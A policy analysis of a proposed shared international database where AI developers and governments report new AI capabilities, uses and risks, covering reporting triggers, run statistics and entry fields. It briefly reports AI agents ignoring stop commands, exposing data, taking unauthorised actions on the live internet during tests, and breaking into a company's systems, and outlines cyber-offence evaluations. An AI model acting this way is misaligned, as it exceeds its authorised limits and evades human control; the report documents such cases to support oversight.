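# A shared international database of new AI capabilities and uses: who would report, and how reports could be checked

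## What the database would record and why it is proposed

The proposed international database of AI capabilities and uses would be a shared record that AI developers and governments update whenever an AI system shows a new capability, someone puts a system to a new use, or a new risk comes to light. No existing database does all of this. Two large public databases collect accounts of AI systems going wrong, mostly from the news. Some laws require developers to report serious events to a regulator. The biggest AI companies publish documents about their own models and share some warnings with each other privately. The proposed database would go further because it would include reports about things that have not gone wrong yet, and governments would file reports as well as receive them.

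### Five terms

A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has used it that way. For example, testers at a company might give a new model the source code of a popular program, and the model might find an unknown security flaw and write code that exploits it. The conditions for this capability include which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, and whether its safeguards were switched on.

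A use is a purpose for which people or organisations actually employ a system. A bank might use this model to find holes in its own software before criminals do. An intelligence service might use it to find holes in somebody else's software, which is a different use of the same capability. A risk is a harm that could follow but has not, such as an extortion gang getting hold of the model. The size of a risk depends on the probability and severity of the harm.

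An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted without authorisation. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case from February 2026 in which an AI agent, a program that acts on its own in someone's accounts, reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. The roundup also lists a near miss from August 2025, when a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic.

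Organisations differ on what counts as an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions now used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Under these definitions, an AI incident requires actual harm to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Anything that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses and risks. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public archive of AI failures, gives the Zoox car an incident number anyway. The OECD's own *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a running log of news stories, uses the OECD definitions but does not always follow them. In November 2026 it listed as an incident a phone scam in the Greek town of Kastoria,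 in which fraudsters imitated the voice of an elderly couple's daughter. The mother saw through it and locked one of the fraudsters in a room, and no money changed hands. The machine-written explanation for the label refers to "harm or attempted harm", but the definition does not include attempted harm.

Capability reports and incident reports differ much more clearly in timing. A capability report requires only a test, while an incident report requires an event that has already happened. In the example above, the company could file a capability report on the day its testers saw the model exploit the flaw, but nobody could file an incident report until somebody used the model to break into a computer.

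The OECD's hazard category could already do part of this job. Perset and Aranda let a "circumstance" count as a hazard as well as an event, and a model that can write working attacks plausibly qualifies. But the definition requires a visible route to harm, so it excludes an ability for which nobody has yet imagined a bad use. A capability report could still record that ability. Capability reports would rest on weaker evidence than incident reports, because an incident has already happened, whereas a capability is a claim about what a system would do again under the same conditions, and that claim is only as good as the test behind it.

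### Who knows what

Engineers at an AI developer train and test a new model, and can put it to work inside the company, long before any customer or official sees it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" and gives the example of early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products build. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products to assess how they might affect a market.

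Internal use is especially hard to see from outside. One entry on Atherton's list concerns an AI agent that Meta used internally. In March 2026, the agent reportedly gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who were not authorized to see it. The case is in a public database because something went wrong. That database does not record internal agents that work well or do something startling but harmless.

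Governments' own uses of AI can also go unreported. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, so a ministry can use it without telling anyone, including the developer. Military uses come to light in much the same way as Meta's agent did. Atherton lists a US Navy unmanned vessel that reportedly capsized a support boat in June 2025 after an inadvertent command, and a purportedly AI-enabled targeting system that press reports linked to a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026. Both are allegations drawn from reporting. In both cases, the use became public, or at least entered the database, only because of the damage.

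The argument for having both developers and states contribute is fairly strong, because the database would otherwise miss either what states do with the models or what laboratories have learned very recently. But it does not establish that either group would share this information.

### What existing records leave out

Incident databases are the most developed of the existing records. The AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026); until 2022 the yearly number had stayed under 100. Human editors check each submission, which improves the records but slows the process, and coverage leans toward English-language media and widely publicized cases. On the database's history page, its maintainers describe it as representative of "public incidents" rather than of all incidents known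 across the industry. They built much of the original collection by searching Google and opening whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of results.

The database's counts do not measure the rate of harm. Atherton reports that it gained 148 new entries between May and July 2026, but multiplying by four would not give the number of incidents in a year, because entries are added after the events they describe, sometimes years after. One entry in that batch concerns an arrest in Maryland in June 2021. The batch also includes many entries from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election media and then searched back through the local press.

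The OECD's monitor is far bigger and much rougher. It held about 19,000 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and everything else. The OECD does not independently verify the stories, and it expects them to cover only a subset of the incidents and hazards that occur.

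The monitor can log odd items as hazards. Its entries for a single day in November included United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and the finances of a start-up that makes humanoid military robots, which had failed to pay its staff after the chief executive borrowed $4.6 million from the company to buy a home. Rising totals are also hard to interpret because, according to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

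Both databases depend largely on what reaches the public. Kolt and colleagues complained in 2024 that such databases track only tangible harms from deployed systems and leave out near misses, vulnerabilities and anticipated risks. That is no longer quite right, given the Zoox entry and the OECD's hazard category, but journalists still can't report a test result that a company keeps private.

In a model registry, developers, or the firms that build on their models, register each model or system with an authority. Officials can use a basic registry to see which models and systems exist and who is responsible for them. But it has no obvious place to record a discovery made about a model months after it was registered, or what customers end up doing with it.

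Company transparency reports come closest to describing capabilities. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a document, often called a model card or system card, with test results and known limits. The company chooses the tests and the wording. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish scores on the same few benchmarks of general ability, but most scores are missing from its matching table for safety and responsible-AI benchmarks. Of the models it compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these benchmarks. The companies do run safety tests internally, but they rarely disclose them in a form that lets outsiders compare models.

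Companies have also been disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on how much they reveal, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in information about what happens once a model is in use. Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, who co-chair the AI Index, also warn that "independent testing does not always confirm what developers report", in a statement printed in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. A shared database that only copied the companies' own documents would have both problems.

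### From sharing incidents to reporting capabilities

The idea of a shared database developed in steps. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made ten recommendations. The fourth was that developers should share more information about AI incidents, including through collaborative channels, so that society would better understand how AI systems can behave in unexpected or undesired ways. Incidents were a small part of the paper, which was more broadly concerned with "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders can test against evidence. It argued that people trust aeroplanes because of the laws, norms and institutions around them, not because of the manufacturers' publicity. It also conceded that some important claims about AI cannot be verified.

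Four years later, Kolt and colleagues proposed a broader reporting framework. Developers would report incidents and near misses, but also evidence of dangerous capabilities before any incident had occurred, including deception, cyber and biological abilities that could help both attackers and defenders, and signs of long-term planning or power-seeking. They would also report current and anticipated uses. The reports are meant to allow early action. For example, if a report described a new cyber capability, national security experts could propose further tests or new governance measures.

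In that scheme, governments, independent experts and other developers receive information about risks and dangerous capabilities, though developers receive it only if they also contribute. Only governments receive details of training and applications. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap heavily. Their example is a technique for aligning a model with its developer's intentions, which is both a safety measure that rivals ought to learn about and a commercial asset.

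In Kolt and colleagues' framework, governments only receive reports. The shared database would also have them contribute reports across borders, so the case for reporting by developers does not automatically apply to reporting by governments.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the members taking part in its information-sharing scheme. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people tend to confuse. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge in several directions, usually before anything has happened. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, normally because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering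 from it.

In March 2025, the Forum's members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Forum warns against letting participation in a sharing scheme trigger legal reporting duties, because companies would then share less. This worry is reasonable, but it is also what one would expect from the firms that would carry those duties.

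The proposed database overlaps with two of the Forum's categories, information sharing and incident reporting. A capability report resembles information sharing because it comes early and helps others prepare. If contributors must file one whenever a defined condition is met, it also resembles incident reporting, and brings the legal exposure that makes companies careful about what they write down. The database does not cover response, because an entry can warn the people who would have to contain an attack, but they would still need staff and a plan.

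### The question in its parts

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, what type of incident they cover, how far a risk must have materialised, how authorities enforce reporting, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. These dimensions were designed for incidents, but most of them apply easily to capabilities and uses.

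The four most important questions about the shared database are who reports, what they report, who receives the reports, and who checks them. Reports could come from the developer that trained a model, the firm or ministry that uses it, an outside body that tests it, or all of them. The database would also need a threshold for how new or dangerous a capability or use must be before it has to be reported. Access to the reports matters because a description of a dangerous capability may help someone who would misuse it.

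Checking reports, which is not one of the seven dimensions, involves two separate problems. The first is correctness, or whether a report's claims are true. An outside tester with access to the model can often make progress on this by rerunning the test. The second is completeness, or whether contributors reported everything they should have, which requires looking for evidence of missing reports.

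## When a new capability, use or risk would have to be reported

Under the proposal, developers and governments would update the database whenever something new turned up, but AI models do something slightly new all the time. A workable rule therefore needs a specific trigger for reporting. There are four obvious candidates: a model crosses a threshold in its developer's own safety framework, it reaches a set score on an agreed test, it changes after release, or someone puts it to a new use. New risks mostly come to light in one of these ways, when a test result or a new use makes some harm look more likely.

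### A threshold in the developer's own framework

A safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the level at which each one calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both have one, and OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber ability. The developer's own testers see such a result first. Frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release, according to *Scaling Securely*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Reporting when a model reaches one of these levels would take little extra work, since the company already runs the tests, and the report could reach other countries before the model reached the public.

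The weakness is that the company sets the threshold, chooses the measurement and can revise both. Two companies could get the same result and only one would have to report it. A company with no safety framework would never have to report. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found no documentation of a safety framework for ten of 30 widely used AI agents. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only one had a published framework, though the companies behind the others may have unpublished internal rules.

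Frameworks also cover only the dangers their writers thought of. The Frontier Model Forum gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber attacks as examples of its "capabilities of concern". A startling ability outside a framework's categories would not trigger anything.

### A score on an agreed test

Contributors could instead agree on a test and a score in advance, so that the same result would trigger a report at every company. The developer usually runs the test and sees the result first, but an outside evaluator with early access to the model can see it at about the same time. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, such access before deploying Claude Mythos Preview.

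The Last Ones, one of the AI Security Institute's tests, illustrates how this trigger would work. A model has to break into a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the aim is to steal data from a protected internal database, and the steps include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

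Suppose the rule had required a report after one success in ten runs. A model with a true success rate of p fails all of n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a true rate of 10% would therefore not trigger a report with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 30%, the rate Mythos Preview scored, the probability is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The table gives the probabilities for other numbers of runs.

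| True success rate | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

The five-run column reflects real tests. The institute ran several models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five times at its full budget of 100 million tokens, which are the fragments of text that models read and write.

Ten straight failures are weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. To reduce the chance of seeing no successes to one in twenty, testers need 29 runs if the true success rate is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. At 100 million tokens a run, even 29 runs could use 2.9 billion tokens.

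An attack that works one time in ten can still matter, because the attacker can try again. Ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, although on a defended network the early failures might expose the attacker.

The rule also has to specify the number of runs. If a single success triggers a report, a model that succeeds on 1% of runs has about a 63% chance of triggering one when a company runs the test 100 times, but less than a 10% chance when it runs the test ten times. Companies that test more carefully would therefore file more reports, which would encourage others to test less.

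The other remedy is to set the reporting threshold well below the ability that people worry about. On this range, the threshold could be based on partial progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 without ever finishing. A threshold of 16 steps on average would have required a report on Opus 4.6, while a threshold of completion would not have required one until Mythos Preview. An average also uses the evidence from every run, whereas a completion rule treats a run that fails at step 31 the same as one that fails at step 2.

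Averages can also mislead, because a model can stall on one awkward step. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part. The AI Security Institute cautions that this failure does not necessarily mean the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment. The arithmetic above is also valid only if the runs are independent. If a fault in the testers' software blocks step nine, thirty runs will fail for the same reason that ten did.

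Even with many runs, the test covers only what its designers built into it. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Tests also quickly become too easy. In the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved each of the six longest tasks in a separate suite of cyber exercises on every attempt, despite a tight token limit. A trigger based on that suite would now fire for every leading model and could not detect further improvement. Somebody would have to keep writing harder tests and getting all the contributors to agree to them, which seems slow when models improve within months.

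### A change after release

A model that was below the reporting threshold at release can cross it later. The AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The institute concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release.

The increase from three successes to six is not strong evidence by itself. If a model's success rate stayed at 45%, two batches of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more persuasive because no model had finished that range before.

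Using more computing power per answer can have a similar effect without any change to the model. On The Last Ones, scores were still rising when the runs hit the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expects they would have kept rising. If a company tests a model at 10 million tokens and later sells it with a budget of 100 million, it hasn't tested the model at the budget it is selling. A simple rule would require each report to state the largest budget tested, and require a new report whenever the product exceeds it.

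Tools are harder to cover because people other than the model's developer can add them. An agent's tools are the functions it can call to do things outside the chat, such as sending email or running code. In December 2024, an unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic added its own version in April 2025, and OpenAI added one that August. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that testing before release cannot account for what users will connect to a model or how they will retrain it.

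The developer is the first to know when a model gets further training or a larger computing budget, while the firm that builds a product on the model is the first to know when it gets new tools. Neither has all the relevant information. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a service with which businesses build their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which customers will use these agents, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. It would make sense for whoever makes a change to report it, but a small firm that adds a tool is unlikely to have its own simulated network for testing a 32-step attack, so it would need to use an evaluator's.

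A rule that requires reports when a model changes also needs a minimum size of change, or companies would be rerunning long tests after every small update. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns that abilities may emerge unexpectedly after deployment and lead to kinds of incident that nobody anticipated. The rule would miss such an ability if a user discovered it in a model that had not changed.

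### A new use

For the first three triggers somebody runs a test. For a new use, somebody has to notice what other people are doing.

The deployer, the company that runs a model and serves it to users, is best placed to notice a new use, because every request and answer passes through its computers. Chan and colleagues explain that others see less. A flight-booking site sees only the requests an agent sends it, and a cloud provider may notice only that someone is running agents on a very large scale. Even the deployer may keep no records. Some business customers buy access on terms that forbid logging, and under its version of these terms in 2024, Google deleted logs after 72 hours. Deployers can still scan this traffic as it passes, but an automatic filter catches behaviour it has been set to look for, so it is a poor way to discover a new use.

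Detailed logs also contain a lot of information about the people whose activity they record. But a shared database wouldn't need individual records, so deployers could send it summary counts instead.

The AI Agent Index records what companies say about their agents. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems, with 33 fields of information on each. The 2025 edition covers 30 agents, with 45 fields on each. The researchers worked from public documents, did no testing of their own, and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. Only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. Of 240 fields about safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) suggested that governance institutions keep their own index.

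An index like this is useful for finding out who makes each agent and what they disclose about it, but much less useful for finding new uses, because it lists the purposes companies advertise, such as research for 12 of the agents and business workflows for 11. It also leaves out products that companies use only internally and agents built for a single field, such as law.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most ambitious attempt to measure use from outside. It looks at the tools available to agents, many of which developers publish through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein searched GitHub and a public registry for servers, the programs that offer these tools, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, unpopular entries and entries that were not servers, which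 left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it or act on the world. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* reports that software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Tools that let an agent act, for example by editing files, sending email or controlling a browser, rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over 16 months. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a change that a financial regulator would want to know about. The work was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England.

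But a download shows only that someone installed a tool, not that an agent ever called it, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. Private tools don't appear at all. General-purpose tools are the biggest gap, because downloads don't show whether a tool that controls a web browser is being used to order groceries or to probe a bank's login page. These tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, so the method reveals less about uses as agents become more flexible. Stein adds that it will stop working if agents start to build their own tools as they need them.

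Since nobody sees uses one by one, "report every new use" is an unpromising rule. A trigger based on totals looks better. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for continuing harms, modelled on banks, which expect some fraud all the time and raise the alarm when losses leave their normal range. The same approach would suit uses: a deployer or an institute would report when some category of use grew abnormally fast. It would still miss a use that is rare and serious. For example, if an intelligence service were looking for flaws in foreign software, the totals would show at most a small increase in software development.

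### Models that anyone can download

None of this works well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Users run these models themselves, so the developer has no logs to examine, and it can't withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can also get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further.

The UK institute found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by only four to seven months, depending on the measure, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Capability reports on closed models can therefore also give governments early warning about open-weight models. If a closed model learns to take over a simulated network in April, governments can guess that a model with a similar ability may be free to download before the end of the year.

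*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), published in October by the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, responds to a New York law that defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that the duty to report should extend across the whole supply chain that puts a model into use, because open weights make it harder for developers to observe incidents. They would also judge risk by an agent's autonomy, the setting it works in and the tools it has, rather than by the computing power behind the model. As evidence of the danger, they cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device.

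The proposal concerns incidents, but it also applies to uses. A hospital that runs an open-weight model, the firm that set it up and the cloud company that rents out the machines can each see something that the model's developer can't. Sharing the duty to report with them would probably bring in reports of ordinary commercial uses. It would do little to get reports from people who run a model on their own hardware and have a reason to hide it, such as criminals or a government ministry.

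The developer's one good chance to report is before it publishes the weights, because afterwards it will know little more than the public about how the model is used. The report should include tests with the safeguards removed and after further training, since some users will do both.

### How broad the duty should be

Together, the four triggers could generate a very large number of reports. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raised this objection to a US AI incident database proposed by the Future Society, a non-profit. He said sweeping requirements would burden the companies that build and deploy AI and lead them to collect unnecessary information. He also said disclosure mandates can backfire and produce little of use. He would prefer a focus on "critical incidents involving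 very specific capabilities".

He has a good case about uses. If each of the 1,578 payment servers in Stein's study had required its own report, officials would have received many near-identical forms and struggled to find the one fact worth knowing, the growth in the total. The objection is weaker for tests of frontier models, because few companies train such models and those companies already run many of the tests.

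His alternative has two conditions, a critical incident and a specific capability, and both cause problems. Waiting for an incident rules out all capability reports, so Mythos Preview's result on The Last Ones would not have counted. Naming the capabilities in advance requires someone to foresee them.

An accident at the UK AI Security Institute shows how much can fall outside a list. On 28 July 2026, the institute set agents a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times across several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the challenge was designed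 to measure whether agents could solve it, so a reporting trigger based on the score would have missed the unauthorised actions. A small sample could also have missed them. At the overall rate of 10 in 122, a batch of ten runs would have included none about 43% of the time.

A rule for reporting incidents can fail to cover a large one. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in three American state laws.

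Gomez and colleagues tested the problem more systematically by writing eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international attention and applying them to ten documented cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's part was clear, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign. They were much harder to apply to harms that build up from many small events. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, and any one of them might rate as only moderately severe. The case still met the criteria because assessors could group incidents with a common cause, which a rule about single critical incidents would not allow. This is decent evidence against a narrow trigger, but the researchers were testing their own criteria on cases they already knew about, so the test can't show how many unforeseen problems a broader rule would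 catch.

A compromise would be to make only some reports compulsory. The Future Society suggested mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary reports for near misses and operational failures. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds reports from citizens. For the shared database, compulsory reports could cover a short list of agreed tests, each with a fixed number of runs and a margin, plus periodic totals for uses. Contributors could also file a brief voluntary notice about anything that surprised them, with no threshold to meet.

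The brief notice answers most of Thierer's complaint about burden, and no other part of this scheme could catch something nobody had listed. But it is also the easiest part for a reluctant company to skip, because no outsider can prove that its engineers were surprised.

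## What an entry would say and who could read it

Most readers of the database would not have access to the model an entry describes, so the entry has to give them enough information to judge the claim. Suppose a developer reported only that its new model could carry out advanced cyber attacks. An official in another country could not tell which version the developer had tested, whether ordinary customers could get the same results, or how often the model had succeeded.

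An entry would cover most of these questions in nine fields: the system and its version, the capability or use, the test conditions, the evidence, the reporter's confidence, the safeguards, the reporter, the date, and the update history.

The safeguards field has to record whether a test was run with the safeguards switched off or on the finished product. Testing without safeguards measures what the model can do, which matters if someone steals it, while testing the finished product measures what a customer could get from it. An entry that mixed the two could alarm people about a product that refuses dangerous requests, or reassure them about a model that would comply once somebody removed the filters.

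An entry should record confidence separately from seriousness, because a company can have weak evidence of something very serious or strong evidence of something minor. A short fixed scale would probably be enough: suspected, supported by the reporter's own tests, or reproduced by someone else. If a test was repeated, the entry should also give the number of runs and successes.

For a use, the conditions field would record who counted, what they counted and over what period, since there is usually no test to describe. An entry on the growth in payment tools that Stein measured would give the number of tools at each date and state that the count did not include private tools.

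### Two existing forms

The OECD already has a standard form for incidents and hazards. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own incident monitor, its portal for product recalls and its scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps.

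Nine of the 29 criteria cover the basics of the report, such as its title, date and supporting material. Four cover the harm, three cover the people and rights affected, and four cover the economic setting. One covers training data, three cover the model, and two cover the system's task and autonomy. The last three are for other information, such as what the company did in response.

Only seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The system's name and version, the date, and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional, so a valid report doesn't have to identify the system. That makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since someone denied a loan by an algorithm may not know who built it, but a frontier developer reporting on its own model can easily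 identify it.

The OECD form is awkward for reporting capabilities. A tester could choose "hazard" as the severity, but would also have to pick a type of harm and describe the system's role, with options such as direct cause, contributing factor and human error. Before anything has happened, the tester can only guess at these. The form is much better for reporting uses, because it has optional fields for the industry, the business function, how widely the system is deployed, and how far it can act without a person.

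*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries that would hold far more information about each model. Before releasing a model, its developer would report its size, the computing power and data used to train it, its general architecture, the security around it and its main purpose. The developer would also describe any other major uses it had found and share the results of any tests it had run, but would not have to run any particular test.

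They would require the reported size and computing power to be within 10% of the true value, and the amount of training data within 5%, but they set no margin for test results. They used size, computing power and data as rough stand-ins for ability because they considered the ability tests of 2024 inadequate. A capability entry needs to emphasize test results instead, because its claim is about those results, and a precise count of the training data does little to help anyone check it.

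| Field in an entry | Perset and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Optional | Required |
| Capability or use | Description of the incident required; task and autonomy optional | Main purpose and major alternative uses |
| Test conditions | Optional steps to reproduce an incident | Brief description of the method |
| Evidence | Supporting material required | Results of tests the developer has run |
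| Confidence | No field | Error margins for size, computing power and data only |
| Safeguards | Optional account of actions taken | Security measures and monitoring after release |
| Reporter | Required | The developer |
| Date | Optional | Date of release |
| History of updates | No field | Developer checks the entry twice a year |

The OECD's reporting framework could still be the starting point. Its entry in the OECD policy directory, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025), lists it as non-binding, and Perset and colleagues expect some adopters to make more of the criteria mandatory. The database's operator could keep the common fields and add others for capability reports only.

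### When the fields don't match

Many countries would probably keep their own records as well, and even two small databases can be hard to combine. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with another public collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). They submitted an incident to each, downloaded the public data and found that only six columns matched: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer.

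AIAAIC had 12 further fields, including the country, the sector and the name of the system. Because it recorded the country, Agarwal and Nene could calculate that 47% of its incidents concerned the United States alone. The AI Incident Database had no country field, so they had to infer from the companies involved that its incidents leaned towards the United States. It did have a field for the people harmed or nearly harmed, which AIAAIC lacked. Neither database held enough information to judge how severe an incident was.

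Incidents are also hard to count because databases overlap and differ in scope. In May 2024 AIAAIC held 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database held 657, but adding these totals would count some incidents twice. AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and there may be many more overlaps. AIAAIC also included a case of scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions, which according to Agarwal and Nene does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

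The same problems would be worse for capabilities. If one country's records had no field for the system's name, an official researching a model would have to search the descriptions and could miss reports that used a different name. A common identifier for each model version would solve this, and McKernon and colleagues propose one for their registries. Countries would also need the same rule for what triggers a report. Otherwise, a higher count in one country might only reflect a lower threshold.

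A common form can also omit information that one group of readers badly needs. *Safety and security are not the same*, an OECD blog post that does not represent the organisation's official view, argues that the common framework includes too little information for security specialists. The framework has no fields for the class of vulnerability, how easily an attacker could exploit it, or how many people already know about it.

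The post uses face recognition to show how security cases differ from other faults. If a camera fails to recognise people with certain features as human, that is a harmful fault with no attacker. If burglars learn to alter their faces so that a home security camera misses them, the risk depends on how easy the trick is, how many burglars know it, and which other cameras use the same parts. The post proposes either extra fields that appear only for security cases or a separate process for them, with a clear route between the two processes.

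Extra fields are a better option for the shared database than a separate security process, which would take a large share of the entries because many of the capabilities people worry about most concern cyber attacks. The fields should remain conditional, because a report about a model that persuades people unusually well has no software vulnerability to classify.

### One entry over eight weeks

OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 illustrate how an entry would change. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber ability in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new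 kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

In the shared database, the confidence field would have read "suspected". The evidence field would have mentioned preliminary internal tests and expert assessments, and the field for test conditions would have been nearly blank. Under safeguards, OpenAI could have listed isolated test environments, monitoring of Astra's actions, and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet OpenAI's stricter security rules. Even an entry with this little detail would have been useful, because OpenAI published its conclusion the day after reaching it and almost four weeks before releasing the model.

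But a reader could reasonably take "cannot rule out" to mean a probability of 5% or 60%. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. That sounds firmer, but OpenAI had already described its evaluations as preliminary on 7 August, so it may not have learned anything new. On a fixed scale, the entry would have stayed at "suspected", and nobody would have needed to compare the wording.

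On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical. OpenAI had run more tests, and Astra got a perfect score on one of them. The company worried that problems from this test had contaminated the result, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Experts also assessed Astra against well-protected software. The confidence field would change to "supported by the reporter's own tests".

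The test conditions would change too. OpenAI noted that the results it showed came from Astra with the access provided through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, and not from the default product. Without that note, a reader could easily assume that any subscriber would get the same abilities. The entry should also specify which part of the Critical definition Astra met, because OpenAI's evidence mostly concerned finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and readers couldn't learn that from the word "Critical" alone.

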